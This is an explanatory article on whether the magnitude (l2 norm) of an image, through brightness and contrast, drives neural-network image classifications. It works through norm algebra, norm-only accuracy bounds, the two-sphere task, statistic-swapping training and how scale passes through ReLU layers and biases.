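# Does the Magnitude of an Image Control What a Neural Network Predicts?

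## What it means for a prediction to depend on image magnitude

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label, such as "dog", "ship" or the digit 7. Most classifiers today are neural networks, long chains of simple arithmetic whose adjustable numbers (the weights) come from training on labelled examples. The input is a list of pixel values, which has a geometric length, or magnitude. Brightness and contrast affect this length. The magnitude hypothesis is that trained classifiers, at some late stage, respond more to this length than to what the picture shows.

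No known paper states the magnitude hypothesis outright. It is assembled from partial findings, some of which count against it. *Permuted AdaIN* (Nuriel, Benaim and Wolf, 2020) comes closest. It recounts that an early face recogniser by Sakai and colleagues, built on a simple neural network, turned out to tell faces apart by the average brightness of the photograph, and it argues that modern networks still rely on brightness, contrast and overall colour. To reduce this reliance, Nuriel and colleagues swapped such statistics between pictures inside the network during training. Accuracy on ImageNet, a large benchmark of labelled photographs, rose from 77.1% to 77.7% for one standard network. But the paper does not claim that magnitude itself affects predictions, or that it outweighs what the picture shows.

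### From pixels to a predicted class

Placing the rows of a 28 by 28 pixel greyscale image end to end gives a vector of 784 numbers. The handwritten digits in MNIST, a standard test collection, are this size, and *Second scaling regime in high-dimensional function approximation and curse of dimensionality* (2026) treats each digit as a point with 784 coordinates between 0 and 1. A colour image has three values per pixel, so one of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 coordinates.

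The vector then passes through layers. A layer is a group of units, each of which takes a weighted sum of the numbers coming in and adds a constant. That constant is the unit's bias, and it is the same whatever the image. Between layers sits a simple nonlinear function, most often the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Belrose and Rigg (2025), in *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, write a network with one hidden layer as

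f(x) = φ(xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂

where x is the image vector, W₁ and W₂ hold the weights, b₁ and b₂ the biases, and φ is the ReLU or a relative of it. Larger networks repeat the pattern. The digit classifier in *Efficient estimation of the ANOVA mean dimension* (2020), for instance, ends with a layer of 128 ReLU units followed by a layer of ten outputs, one per digit.

Those outputs start as scores called logits. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total. The class with the largest logit gets the largest probability and becomes the prediction. With two classes and logits of 2 and 1, the probabilities are 0.73 and 0.27. If both logits double, to 4 and 2, the probabilities become 0.88 and 0.12, so the classifier is more confident but predicts the same class.

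### The norm combines brightness and contrast

The l2 norm of a vector, also called the Euclidean norm, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Tygert, Szlam and colleagues (2015), in *Convolutional networks and learning invariant to homogeneous multiplicative scalings*, call it simply the vector's "scale". For an image x with n pixel values the squared norm is

‖x‖² = x₁² + x₂² + … + xₙ²

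Two familiar quantities are hidden in this sum. Let m be the mean pixel value, which is the image's brightness, and v the variance of the pixel values around that mean. The square root of v, the standard deviation, is a common measure of contrast. Multiplying out the definition of the variance gives v = (x₁² + … + xₙ²)/n − m², and rearranging gives

‖x‖² = n(m² + v)

For a given image size, brightness and contrast determine the raw norm. Take a toy image with four pixels, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Its squared norm is 0.04 + 0.16 + 0.36 + 0.64 = 1.20. The mean is 0.5 and the variance is 0.05, which give the same result, 4 × (0.5² + 0.05) = 1.20. A flat grey image with every pixel at about 0.548 has the same squared norm but no contrast. An experimenter who changes the norm therefore has to say whether brightness, contrast or both changed.

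A weighted sum of pixels can track brightness exactly, because the mean is a weighted sum with equal weights. The norm depends on squared pixel values, so no weighted sum can equal it, and a network has to use its nonlinear units to build something like a square. Belrose and Rigg trained a one-hidden-layer ReLU network on MNIST and found that a quadratic function of the pixels explained over 95% of the variance in its outputs, so a network of this kind can come close to computing a quadratic. But the squared norm is a specific quadratic that gives each pixel's square equal weight and contains no products of different pixels. The leading quadratic feature Belrose and Rigg drew for the digit 3 had recognisable traces of a 3 in it, which a pure norm detector would not have.

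### Raw and standardised pixels

Most networks never receive raw pixel values. The usual preparation subtracts the mean of the whole dataset, μ, from every pixel and divides by the dataset's standard deviation, σ. The squared norm of these standardised pixels is

‖z‖² = n((m − μ)² + v)/σ²

The contrast term works as before, but the brightness term now measures how far the image's brightness lies from the dataset average, in either direction. For the toy image, suppose μ = 0.5 and σ = 0.25.

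| Image | Raw pixels | Raw squared norm | Standardised pixels | Standardised squared norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 | 1.20 | −1.2, −0.4, 0.4, 1.2 | 3.20 |
| Every pixel darkened by 0.1 | 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 | 0.84 | −1.6, −0.8, 0, 0.8 | 3.84 |
| Every pixel halved | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.30 | −1.6, −1.2, −0.8, −0.4 | 4.80 |
| Black | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | −2, −2, −2, −2 | 16.00 |

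Darkening the picture lowers its raw norm and raises its standardised norm. A black image has the smallest possible raw norm, but in this example its standardised squared norm is five times that of the original and equal to that of an all-white image. Darkening a picture that is much brighter than average lowers both norms, but the two move in opposite directions often enough that "high-norm images" is ambiguous unless we know whether the norm is computed from raw or standardised pixels.

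Halving an image's raw pixel values is a radial rescaling, which shortens the vector but keeps its direction. After standardisation, the same edit also changes the direction of the network's input, as the table's fourth column shows. A theorem about multiplying a network's input by a constant therefore does not automatically cover a dimmed photograph.

Some pipelines remove differences in magnitude before the main part of the network processes the image. Huang, Chen and Chung (2026), in *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle*, describe a per-image contrast normalisation that subtracts each image's own mean and divides by its own standard deviation. Every image then has mean 0 and variance 1, so by the formula above every squared norm equals n, and no later layer can use a difference in norm. The first layer of the network in *ConwayNet*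 (2026) similarly normalises each image using its median and contrast, so the network's output does not depend on absolute contrast. One odd result is that the network assigned all uniform grey images to a single class with probability 1.00. Dataset-wide standardisation does not equalise norms, because it applies the same shift and division to every image, so bright images stay brighter than dark ones.

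### Global statistics, content and shortcuts

The norm is a global image statistic, which Nuriel and colleagues define as a quantity measured from all the pixels of an image, such as the mean or standard deviation. Brightness, contrast and overall colour are the usual examples. The norm belongs in this group because it does not depend on the order of the pixels. Shuffling the pixels of a photograph turns the picture into noise but leaves the norm unchanged.

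Semantic content is the arrangement of parts by which a person would name the object. The shuffling destroys this arrangement, while a change of brightness or contrast preserves it. *Input Similarity from the Neural Network Perspective* (2021) uses a looser notion of semantic content, whether the same kind of objects are present, and points out that pixel-by-pixel distance does not capture it, since a small shift or rotation can make the distance between two images large. That distance is the l2 norm of the difference between the two images. It is easy to confuse with the norm of a single image, which hardly changes when an object moves a few pixels.

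Image statistics and content are distinct, but they are correlated in real photographs, where forest scenes are green and city scenes are grey. *Content Bias in Deep Learning Image Age Approximation* (2023), which studies networks that estimate when a photograph was taken, proposes a test that replaces an image with its average colour, removing all structure. If the network still succeeds, it proposes inferring that the network was exploiting content, because average colour depends so strongly on the scene. By the definition above, the same result would show reliance on a global statistic. Both descriptions are fair, so a correlation between norm and predicted class does little on its own to show whether a network relies on magnitude or content.

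A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but isn't what the label means, so it fails when conditions change. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) gives the example of a classifier that recognises ships by the water around them. Such a classifier might miss a ship in a dry dock. The norm could also be a shortcut when one class's images happen to be brighter than another's.

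Not every known shortcut that involves colour or brightness is a norm shortcut. *Exposing Image Classifier Shortcuts with Counterfactual Frequency (CoF) Tables* (2024) gave each class of MNIST digits its own background colour, and a network reached nearly 100% accuracy within a few epochs (passes through the training data). The most common pixel value in each image was enough to identify its class. But pure red and pure blue have the same length as vectors of three colour values, so a network can use colour to separate classes that the raw norm could not. In *Seeing Why* (2026), a study of quantum and optical classifiers, the shortcut involved brightness. The leopard pictures had a dark top row, with a mean brightness of 50 against 150 for the other classes. Painting over a two-pixel border with each picture's own mean cut one model's accuracy on leopards to 10%, and its overall accuracy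 from 62% to 47%. The model depended heavily on brightness in a particular place, and shuffling the pixels would have removed that cue without changing the norm.

### Three claims of increasing strength

"The prediction depends on magnitude" can mean at least three things, and people often cite evidence for a weak version to support a strong one.

The confidence claim is that changing an image's magnitude changes the probability the classifier assigns to its answer. Such a change is almost unavoidable. *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations* (Grabska-Barwińska, 2020) notes that scaling the input does not affect the ranking of the classes in a system without biases, such as a linear classifier that only takes weighted sums. Doubling every input value in such a classifier doubles every logit, so, as in the softmax example above, confidence rises from 0.73 to 0.88 while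 the answer stays the same.

The class claim is that changing an image's magnitude changes the predicted class. Biases make this possible, but not inevitable, because they stay fixed while the rest of the sum grows or shrinks. Tygert and colleagues built a classifier whose choice cannot change when the input is multiplied by a positive constant, because its layers pass the multiplication straight through and its last stage divides the output vector by its own length before choosing a class. In ordinary networks the claim has to be tested, and there is some evidence for it. In *Evaluating Black-Box Vulnerabilities with Wasserstein-Constrained Data Perturbations* (2026), shifting the brightness of Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing, changed how often the classifier chose each class, by different amounts for different garments. But the procedure clips pixels that leave the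 valid range, which can also erase detail, so the effect may not come from magnitude alone.

The dominance claim, that magnitude decides the class more than content does, is the magnitude hypothesis proper. Establishing it requires cases where magnitude points to one class and content to another, because even a large sensitivity to brightness does not show which of the two has more influence.

In a toy experiment, *How Do ConvNets Understand Image Intensity?* (2023) generated grey images with one object each and labelled them by the object's intensity, using interleaved bands so that telling dark from light would not be enough. A smaller network classified 91.7% of the images correctly, against a base rate of 35.3%. With the pixels shuffled, which keeps the norm and removes all shape, it still classified 84.5% correctly. Most of its performance therefore did not depend on shape, as one would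 hope in a task about intensity, but the network had also learned to use shape. The label, however, was the object's intensity, not the norm of the whole image.

*Ironing Out the Squiggles*, an essay on adversarial examples, describes a purer case, in which a network classifies points on two spheres and only the norm, either 1 or 1.3, distinguishes the classes. The trained network was almost always right, but it still assigned some points on one sphere to the other. Training produced only an approximation to the norm, even though the norm alone determined the class. We can't conclude much about photographs from either experiment, because photographs also have content, which usually predicts the label far better.

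### Two readings of "late-stage"

"Late" can refer to training or to depth. A network starts training with random weights and improves over thousands of small updates, so one can save copies along the way and test whether the last copies depend on magnitude more than the early ones. If "late" refers to depth, the question is what the last layers of a single, finished network respond to. *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks* (2026) uses the common division of a classifier into a feature extractor, which turns the image into an internal representation, and a linear head, which turns that representation into one score per class. The two meanings are independent, since a network has late layers from its first training step.

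In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) found that networks were quite sensitive to simple statistics early in training and less so by the end. This is awkward for the training reading, but it bears on the norm only indirectly. The statistics are the means and covariances of pixels across a whole class of images, which determine the average squared norm of the class but also contain a good deal of information about spatial layout.

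On the depth reading, "magnitude" can mean the length of a hidden layer's activations, called the feature norm, which need not follow the input norm. *The Importance of Phase in Neural Representations* (2026) studies another quantity, the pattern of magnitudes within hidden activations. Replacing each image's pattern with an average over many images left accuracy near the original 78%. This is evidence against the pattern deciding the class, but the experiment did not test the input norm.

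In *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning* (2026), "norm" means the size of the network's weights rather than the magnitude of the image. The shortcut is a coloured border around small photographs. The weights of the output layer shrank by 45% from their peak and those of the first layer by 31%, which the paper interprets as the output layer being the first to stop relying on the shortcut. When the border matched the label in every training picture, the network never stopped relying on it, and accuracy on pictures without the shortcut ended at 10.2%, about chance for ten classes.

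## How much the norm and other global statistics reveal about the class

A network can use an image's norm to tell dogs from ships only if the two classes have different distributions of norms. It therefore makes sense to measure how much norms differ between classes before testing whether a network uses the difference.

### Norm-only accuracy

Norm-only accuracy is the best accuracy any classifier could reach if its only input were the norm of each image. Let r be the norm, P(c) the share of images that belong to class c, and p(r|c) the distribution of norms within that class. For an image of norm r, the best guess is the class with the largest value of P(c)p(r|c). Adding up these largest values over all possible norms gives

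A = ∫ max_c P(c) p(r|c) dr

Suppose two classes are equally common, and their norms are normally distributed with the same spread and means one standard deviation apart. The best rule puts a cut-off halfway between the means, half a standard deviation from each. A normal variable falls on the correct side of that cut-off 69.1% of the time, so no classifier that uses only the norm can exceed that accuracy. The same calculation works for other distances between the means.

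| Distance between the two means, in standard deviations | Norm-only accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% |
| 0.5 | 59.9% |
| 1 | 69.1% |
| 2 | 84.1% |
| 3 | 93.3% |
| 4 | 97.7% |

The norm can be informative even when both classes have the same mean norm. If one class has twice the spread of the other, guessing the wider class whenever the norm is unusually small or large is correct 66.1% of the time. More classes make the task harder. With ten equally common classes whose mean norms are evenly spaced over two standard deviations, norm-only accuracy is about 18%, compared with 10% for random guessing.

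A classifier that beats this bound can't be using the norm alone. In the first example, any norm-only rule is right on at most 69.1% of images. If a network is right on 95%, then there are at least 25.9% on which the network is right and the rule is wrong.

This conclusion is fairly strong for a measurement that takes little work, but it has important limits. The bound is an average, so the network could still rely on the norm for a few unusual images, such as photographs so dark that little content is visible. The bound also applies only to the data used to compute it. If a new camera makes every picture brighter, a network that gives the norm even a modest weight may start making mistakes that the old bound doesn't cover.

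The norm can also help in combination with other information, which the bound misses. For example, cats might be brighter than dogs in indoor pictures and darker than dogs in outdoor pictures, in equal numbers, so that the two classes have the same overall distribution of norms. Norm-only accuracy would then be 50%, but the norm would still help any network that can tell indoors from outdoors. High norm-only accuracy also would not show that a network uses the norm, because the content may predict the class just as well.

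How much the norm reveals about the class also depends on how the pixels are preprocessed. Raw and standardised pixels give different norms and so different bounds. After the per-image contrast normalisation described earlier, every image has the same norm, so norm-only accuracy drops to the share of images in the most common class.

### Ink and contrast in real datasets

The pixels of MNIST's handwritten digits are nearly binary, as Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) point out in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*. Since 0 and 1 equal their own squares, the squared raw norm is roughly the sum of the pixel values, or the total amount of ink. A 1 usually takes less ink than an 8, so guessing the digit from the amount of ink should be more accurate than guessing at random.

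Ink alone can't come close to what networks achieve, though. An ordinary network that Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) trained for *Adversarial Spheres* misclassified only 0.7% of MNIST digits. If the amount of ink in each digit class followed a normal distribution, with equal spreads and evenly spaced means, neighbouring means would have to be about 5.3 standard deviations apart for ink alone to do as well. Handwritten digits aren't that well separated, because a 1 in thick pen can easily use more ink than a 7 in thin pen.

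Benchmark papers don't usually report how accurately the norm alone predicts the class, but anyone with the images and labels can estimate it. They can sort the training images into bins by norm, assign each bin its most common class, and measure this rule's accuracy on separate images. Very narrow bins fit chance patterns in the training images, so accuracy on those same images would overstate how informative the norm is.

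Huang and colleagues note that differences in contrast give photographs different centred norms, or distances from the dataset's average image. On ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 by 32 pixel colour photographs in ten classes, normalisations that reduce such differences changed the local geometry of the data. The norm could therefore help a classifier, but only if it varies with the class. In *Evaluating Black-Box Vulnerabilities with Wasserstein-Constrained Data Perturbations*, brightening pictures of clothing made a classifier less likely to predict "sandal" or "sneaker". Brightness may therefore carry some class information there too, although the brightening procedure can also erase detail.

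### A task where the norm is the label

The two-sphere task mentioned earlier, from Gilmer and colleagues, removes the content that always accompanies the norm in photographs. To generate each point, they drew 500 random numbers from a normal distribution and divided the resulting vector by its length, which gives a point in a random direction at distance 1 from the origin. They left half of the points on this inner sphere, moved the other half out to distance 1.3, and labeled each point by its sphere. Norm-only accuracy is therefore 100%. Both classes have the same distribution of directions, so direction alone predicts the label no better than chance.

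Nearest-neighbour classification fails on the outer sphere, as *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) points out, because points there are typically closer to points on the inner sphere than to each other. In 500 dimensions two random directions are almost always close to perpendicular, so two points on the outer sphere are typically 1.3 × √2 ≈ 1.84 apart, while a point on the outer sphere and one on the inner sphere are only about √(1 + 1.69) ≈ 1.64 apart. A classifier therefore has to compute something like a length.

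Gilmer and colleagues designed one network to make this easy. Each of its hidden units takes a weighted sum of the inputs and squares it. The output adds up the squares, multiplies by a number and adds a constant. If each weighted sum simply picked out one coordinate, the total would be the squared norm. In general, one can rotate the coordinates so that the network assigns a point z to the outer sphere when

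α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² > 1

where the coefficients α depend on the learned weights. If all of the coefficients are equal, this is exactly a threshold on the norm. They don't need to be equal for the network to be perfect, however. A point on the inner sphere that lies entirely along axis i has zᵢ² = 1, so αᵢ must not exceed 1. The corresponding point on the outer sphere has zᵢ² = 1.69, so αᵢ must be at least 1/1.69 ≈ 0.59. The network makes no errors at all if every coefficient lies between 0.59 and 1.

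When trained on a fresh supply of points, 50 million in total, the network found such a solution. When trained on a fixed set of one million, it still made no errors on 20 million test points, but most of its 500 coefficients were outside the range (Gilmer and colleagues report 325 in one place and 394 in another). They also started a network from a perfect solution and continued training. The average loss fell, but errors appeared within 1,000 steps, because training minimizes the average loss and gives rare points no special weight.

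A network can be this wrong and still pass the test because a typical point's length is spread over all 500 coordinates. Suppose half of the coefficients are 0.4 and half are 1.2, so all of them are outside the range. Their average is 0.8, so the sum is close to 0.8 for nearly every point on the inner sphere and close to 0.8 × 1.69 ≈ 1.35 for nearly every point on the outer sphere. The errors in the coefficients cancel, and a random sample will practically never contain a misclassified point.

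A more ordinary network, with two hidden layers of ReLU units, behaved much the same. After 50 million training points, it made no errors on 20 million test points. To search for errors directly, Gilmer and colleagues took a correctly classified point and moved it in small steps in whatever direction most increased the network's error, keeping its norm fixed. The search found misclassified points at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. The network also confidently assigned some points with a norm above 2 to the inner sphere, whose points all have norm 1. The search did not find errors in tasks with fewer than 100 dimensions, though errors may exist there too.

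Jacobsen and colleagues showed the same weakness with a classifier they wrote by hand. It computes the norm from 490 of the 500 coordinates and ignores the other ten, but is still close to 100% accurate. Someone who knows which coordinates it ignores can fool it in two ways. Moving enough of an outer point's length into those coordinates makes the classifier assign the point to the inner sphere, although its norm is still 1.3. Adding length to an inner point in the same coordinates moves it onto the outer sphere without changing the classifier's answer.

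Networks can learn a very good substitute for the norm when nothing else predicts the label. They needed very many examples to do it, and the substitute was accurate for typical points but was not the norm itself. So if a network trained on photographs agreed with a norm-based rule on ordinary test images, that would be weak evidence that it computes a norm.

Gilmer and colleagues also proved a limit for every classifier on this task. If a classifier gets a share p of the inner sphere right, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most roughly Φ⁻¹(p)/√n, where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. At 99% accuracy in 500 dimensions, that is about 0.10. The result depends on the points being spread evenly over a sphere, which images are not. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment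 of deep learning, calls the result a warning about geometry and adds that real images may lie near a structured, lower-dimensional surface. On MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a set that contained 1% of the digits and was, on average, 6.59 away from a digit. Their trained network's errors were only 1.3 away on average, so the geometry of the data does not explain why they were that close.

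### Swapping statistics inside the network

Networks might rely on global statistics other than the norm. Nuriel and colleagues try to reduce that reliance with permuted AdaIN, the swapping method mentioned earlier. AdaIN, or adaptive instance normalisation, is an image-generation technique that gives one picture the colours and overall look of another.

The method works on the output of convolutional layers. A convolutional layer slides small filters over the image, and each filter produces a channel, which is a grid of numbers recording how strongly the filter responds at each position. During training the network processes images in batches, and permuted AdaIN adds these steps after each convolutional layer:

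1. With probability 0.01, pair each image in the batch with another one by shuffling the batch at random. Otherwise leave everything unchanged.
2. For each channel of each image, compute the mean μ and standard deviation σ over all positions.
3. Subtract the image's own mean and divide by its own standard deviation.
4. Multiply by the partner's standard deviation and add the partner's mean.

For an image a with partner b, the result is

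σ(b) × (a − μ(a))/σ(a) + μ(b)

The image keeps its label, and the spatial pattern in each channel is unchanged. The paper's formula for the whole procedure has the probability the wrong way round, but the abstract and experiments show that 0.01 is the chance of swapping. Each layer swaps independently with this probability, so in a network with 50 such layers, about 40% of training passes include at least one swap. No layers swap at test time.

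A channel with N positions, mean μ and standard deviation σ has squared length N(μ² + σ²), by the same algebra that gave the norm of an image in terms of brightness and contrast. Swapping the means and standard deviations therefore swaps the length of every channel, and with it the feature norm of the layer. It also swaps much more than the norm, since a layer with 256 channels has 512 such statistics and only one feature norm.

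Accuracy rose for every network that Nuriel and colleagues tried. The gains ranged from 0.6 to 1.7 percentage points for five networks on CIFAR-100, which has small photographs in 100 classes, and from 0.6 to 0.8 points for three networks on ImageNet. Some pictures may show why. The standard network labelled a shark lying on land a pillow, while the network trained with swapping labelled it a shark. The swapping-trained network also labelled a picture of an ostrich behind a chain-link fence "chainlink fence", which counted as an error although the fence is visible.

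Nuriel and colleagues take the gains as a sign that ordinary networks rely too much on global statistics. That is a reasonable reading, but the evidence is indirect, because random disturbances during training often improve accuracy, whatever they disturb. But replacing an image's statistics with random numbers, instead of those of another image, lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100 to 57.3%, compared with 76.1% without any swapping. Using the same partner at every layer lowered it to 68.0%. The benefit thus depends on details of the procedure that the idea that networks overuse brightness does not fully predict.

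The location of the swap in the network also matters. The results below are for an 18-layer network on CIFAR-100, whose layers are grouped into blocks numbered from the input.

| Blocks with swapping | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 76.1% |
| 0 | 76.1% |
| 1 | 75.9% |
| 2 | 76.1% |
| 3 | 76.5% |
| 4 | 77.5% |
| 3 and 4 | 78.1% |
| All | 77.8% |

The whole benefit comes from swapping in the last two blocks. This does not show that late layers depend on magnitude, because the statistics of a late channel reflect content rather than brightness. If a filter deep in the network responds to wheels, its mean over all positions indicates how much of the picture looks like wheels. Swapping in the first block, where channels are still close to the pixels and their statistics close to brightness and contrast, did not improve accuracy.

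Results on corrupted images suggest the same conclusion. Nuriel and colleagues tested a network on a version of ImageNet with added noise, blur, fog and similar corruptions. Swapping lowered the average error score from 76.7 to 72.8. The score fell most for pixelated images, from 77 to 66, but only from 57 to 55 for changes in brightness. The network already handled brightness better than any other corruption, so it had less room to improve there. Still, one would not expect this pattern if swapping mainly corrected a reliance on brightness.

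None of these experiments measures how much an ordinary network relies on the statistics. At a swapping probability of 0.01, each layer keeps an image's own statistics 99% of the time, so even the retrained network can still use them. A more direct test would swap statistics between images in a classifier after training and count how often its answer changes to the partner's class. Nuriel and colleagues swapped statistics after training only in an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. The reconstructions took on the partner's colours but kept the original image's fine detail.

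### Filtering out fine detail

Networks may also depend on statistics that have little to do with magnitude. In *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities*, Jo and Bengio (2017) asked how networks can do so well on new images but fail on images with tiny, deliberately chosen changes. They hypothesized that training and test images share many superficial regularities, and that a network can score well by learning them without learning what the objects are.

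To test this, Jo and Bengio made two altered versions of each dataset, keeping the same objects but changing the statistics. They used the Fourier transform, which expresses an image as a sum of wave patterns, from broad waves that describe gradual shading to fine waves that describe edges and grain. For the first version, they removed all waves finer than a certain limit, which blurs the picture slightly. For the second, they removed each wave with probability 0.1, using the same random selection for every image. People could still recognise the objects in both versions.

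They then trained networks on one version and tested them on all three. These are the error rates of a 200-layer network on CIFAR-10. The gap is the difference between the highest and lowest error in a row.

| Training images | Error on original images | Error with fine waves removed | Error with random waves removed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.22% | 23.37% | 11.26% | 18.15 |
| Fine waves removed | 6.35% | 7.07% | 17.09% | 10.74 |
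| Random waves removed | 6.47% | 34.19% | 5.9% | 28.29 |
| All three | 5.37% | 7.25% | 6.3% | 1.88 |

A network trained on the original pictures made more than four times as many errors when the fine waves were missing. Adding layers hardly helped, since a 92-layer network still had a gap of 20.21 points. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the pattern was similar, but the largest gap was only 7.89 points.

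The Fourier transform connects this with the norm, because the squared norm of an image equals the sum of the squared strengths of its waves when the transform is scaled as Jo and Bengio scaled it. Their first filter keeps the broadest component, which is the mean brightness, and lowers the contrast only by as much as the removed waves contributed. In natural images the fine waves are weak, and most of the strength is in the broad and medium ones. The filter should therefore change the norm very little, but the error rate rose from 5% to 23%. The network was almost certainly missing something other than magnitude.

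Jo and Bengio conclude that such networks tend to learn surface regularities instead of higher-level concepts. The table is better evidence that the networks learn surface regularities than that they fail to learn concepts. Even with the fine waves missing, the network trained on original images classified 77% of images correctly on a ten-class task, so it must have learned a good deal that survives the filtering. Training on all three versions nearly closed the gap. Jo and Bengio suspect that this only gives a network a superficial tolerance of the particular filters, without teaching it the concepts. Their experiment can't settle that, because it didn't test the network on a third kind of filter.

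This study and that of Nuriel and colleagues both used convolutional networks. The results may not carry over to transformers, the other main type of image classifier, which process an image as a sequence of patches.

### Textures, where a statistic is the content

Relying on statistics is the right solution for some labels, although it has looked like a fault so far. A photograph of a gravel path shows gravel however the stones are arranged. A photograph of the next metre of the path would have the same label, because the two photographs have similar statistics even though no pixel matches.

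*Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks* builds a classifier on this idea. It treats each texture as a random process and each photograph as one sample from it, so the classifier has to identify the process from a single sample. This is possible if the process is ergodic, meaning that an average over one large sample is close to the average over all the samples the process could produce. For example, a big enough patch of gravel contains every typical arrangement of stones many times over.

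The idea goes back to the vision researcher Julesz, who proposed in 1962 that people perceive textures through statistics of this kind. In a later formulation there is a fixed list of measurements φ₁ to φ_K, and two textures P and Q look the same to people exactly when

E_P[φₖ] = E_Q[φₖ] for every k from 1 to K

where E stands for the average over samples. On this view, nothing else about a texture matters for recognising it.

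The measurements in the 2026 classifier come from the scattering transform, which compares the image at every position with a wavelet, a small ripple of a particular size and orientation. The results are positive in some places and negative in others, so the transform takes their absolute values to keep them from canceling in an average. It can repeat these steps with a second wavelet before averaging over positions. Each sequence of wavelets gives one number, which measures how much structure of that kind the image contains. Averaging discards the location of the structure, which does not matter for a texture.

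Like the norm, these numbers are statistics of the whole image, but they describe how neighbouring pixels relate. Shuffling the pixels of a gravel photograph would change them but not the norm. Dimming the photograph by half would halve both the norm and these numbers, but the ratios between these numbers, which can identify the texture, would stay the same. The norm is therefore a poor way to recognise gravel, even though other statistics of the whole image can identify it.

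Nuriel and colleagues found a similar separation in practice. They froze their trained networks and fitted a new linear classifier to the last internal representation to sort pictures of surfaces into 64 textures. Accuracy on textures was highest at a swapping probability of 0.01, which also gave the best accuracy on objects. Making each channel's mean and standard deviation less reliable therefore slightly improved texture recognition.

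Whether a statistic is a shortcut depends on the label. Average brightness is a shortcut for telling cats from dogs, but a sensible cue for telling daytime photographs from nighttime ones. On the two spheres, the norm defines the label, so a network that computed it perfectly would have learned the intended task.

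## How the scale of an image passes through a network

The input norm can influence a prediction only if the network's layers carry it through to the logits. Some layers pass on a change of scale, while others divide it out. For many architectures, a few lines of algebra therefore show whether magnitude could affect the predicted class.

### Networks without biases

Take a ReLU network whose units have no biases, and multiply its input x by a positive number a. The first layer computes weighted sums. If every number going into a weighted sum becomes a times larger, so does the sum:

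(ax)W₁ = a(xW₁)

The ReLU, φ(t) = max(0, t), preserves the factor, because multiplying t by a positive number never changes its sign:

φ(at) = aφ(t)

The first layer's output is therefore a times what it was. This output is the input to the second layer, where the same two steps apply, and so on up to the logits. If f(x) stands for all the logits together, then

f(ax) = a f(x)

A network with this property is called homogeneous. Convolutions are also weighted sums, so they preserve the factor. Max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small patch, also preserves it, as does adding the outputs of two layers. The proof therefore covers most ordinary convolutional networks once their biases are removed.

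Multiplying all logits by the same positive number changes the confidence but not the predicted class. If two classes have logits 2a and a, softmax gives the first class a probability of 73% at a = 1, 99.3% at a = 5, and 52.5% at a = 0.1. At a = 0, each class gets 50%.

This rules out some uses of magnitude. In the two-sphere task of Gilmer and colleagues, every point on the outer sphere lies on the same ray from the origin as a point on the inner sphere. A ReLU network without biases has to give both points the same class, so its expected accuracy is 50% however long it trains. The quadratic network in that study can separate the spheres only because it adds a constant at the end, without which its output would have the same sign for every point.

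The proof covers only multiplication. Adding the same amount to every pixel also makes an image brighter, but it changes the vector's direction, which can change the class. Suppose an image has two pixels, x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, and the logits for the two classes are x₁ and 1.5x₂. The first class wins by 3 to 1.5. After adding 4 to both pixels, the second class wins by 7.5 to 7.

Homogeneity is more of a problem when the output is a quantity instead of a class. In *Exploiting Invariance in Training Deep Neural Networks*, Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2022) point out that a network that draws boxes around objects could enlarge a box just because the picture became brighter. To prevent this, they divide each image's activations by their own scale at every layer. They report that simple classification works well without this step but warn that object detection may not, as one would expect if choosing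 the largest logit already discards the scale.

The result also depends on the ReLU. Functions such as tanh flatten out for large inputs, so they don't preserve the factor a. *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality* (Combette, Pustelnik and Venaille, 2026) studies very wide, untrained networks with such activation functions. At one particular setting of the random weights, the average squared activation shrinks with depth, but the angle between two inputs still affects the angle between their activations in deep layers.

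With tanh, this shrinking also makes the size of the signal in later layers depend little on the image's original scale. Let q be the average squared weighted sum in a layer. When q is small, its value in the next layer is roughly q − 2q², so 1/q grows by about 2 per layer. If two images start with q at 0.2 and 0.1, then 1/q starts at 5 and 10. After 50 layers it is about 105 and 110, so the twofold difference in q has shrunk to about 5%. Training changes the weights, so a trained classifier may behave differently.

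### Biases and mean subtraction

The proof fails if the network has biases, because they don't scale with the image. Suppose the second class in the earlier example has a bias of 1. The logits are then 2a and a + 1.

| Scale a | First class without the bias | First class with the bias | Predicted class with the bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 26.9% | Second |
| 0.5 | 62.2% | 37.8% | Second |
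| 1 | 73.1% | 50.0% | Tie |
| 2 | 88.1% | 73.1% | First |
| 5 | 99.3% | 98.2% | First |

The class flips at a = 1. Below that scale the bias decides, and above it the image does. But this is not a threshold on the norm. In a linear classifier with weights w₁ and w₂ and biases b₁ and b₂, the two logits tie when

a = (b₂ − b₁) / ((w₁ − w₂)·x)

The denominator measures how strongly the image supports the first class over the second, so the prediction can change at different scales for two images with the same norm. If the formula gives a negative number, scaling the image never changes the prediction. An image that clearly shows the first class has to be much dimmer than an ambiguous one before the bias changes the prediction.

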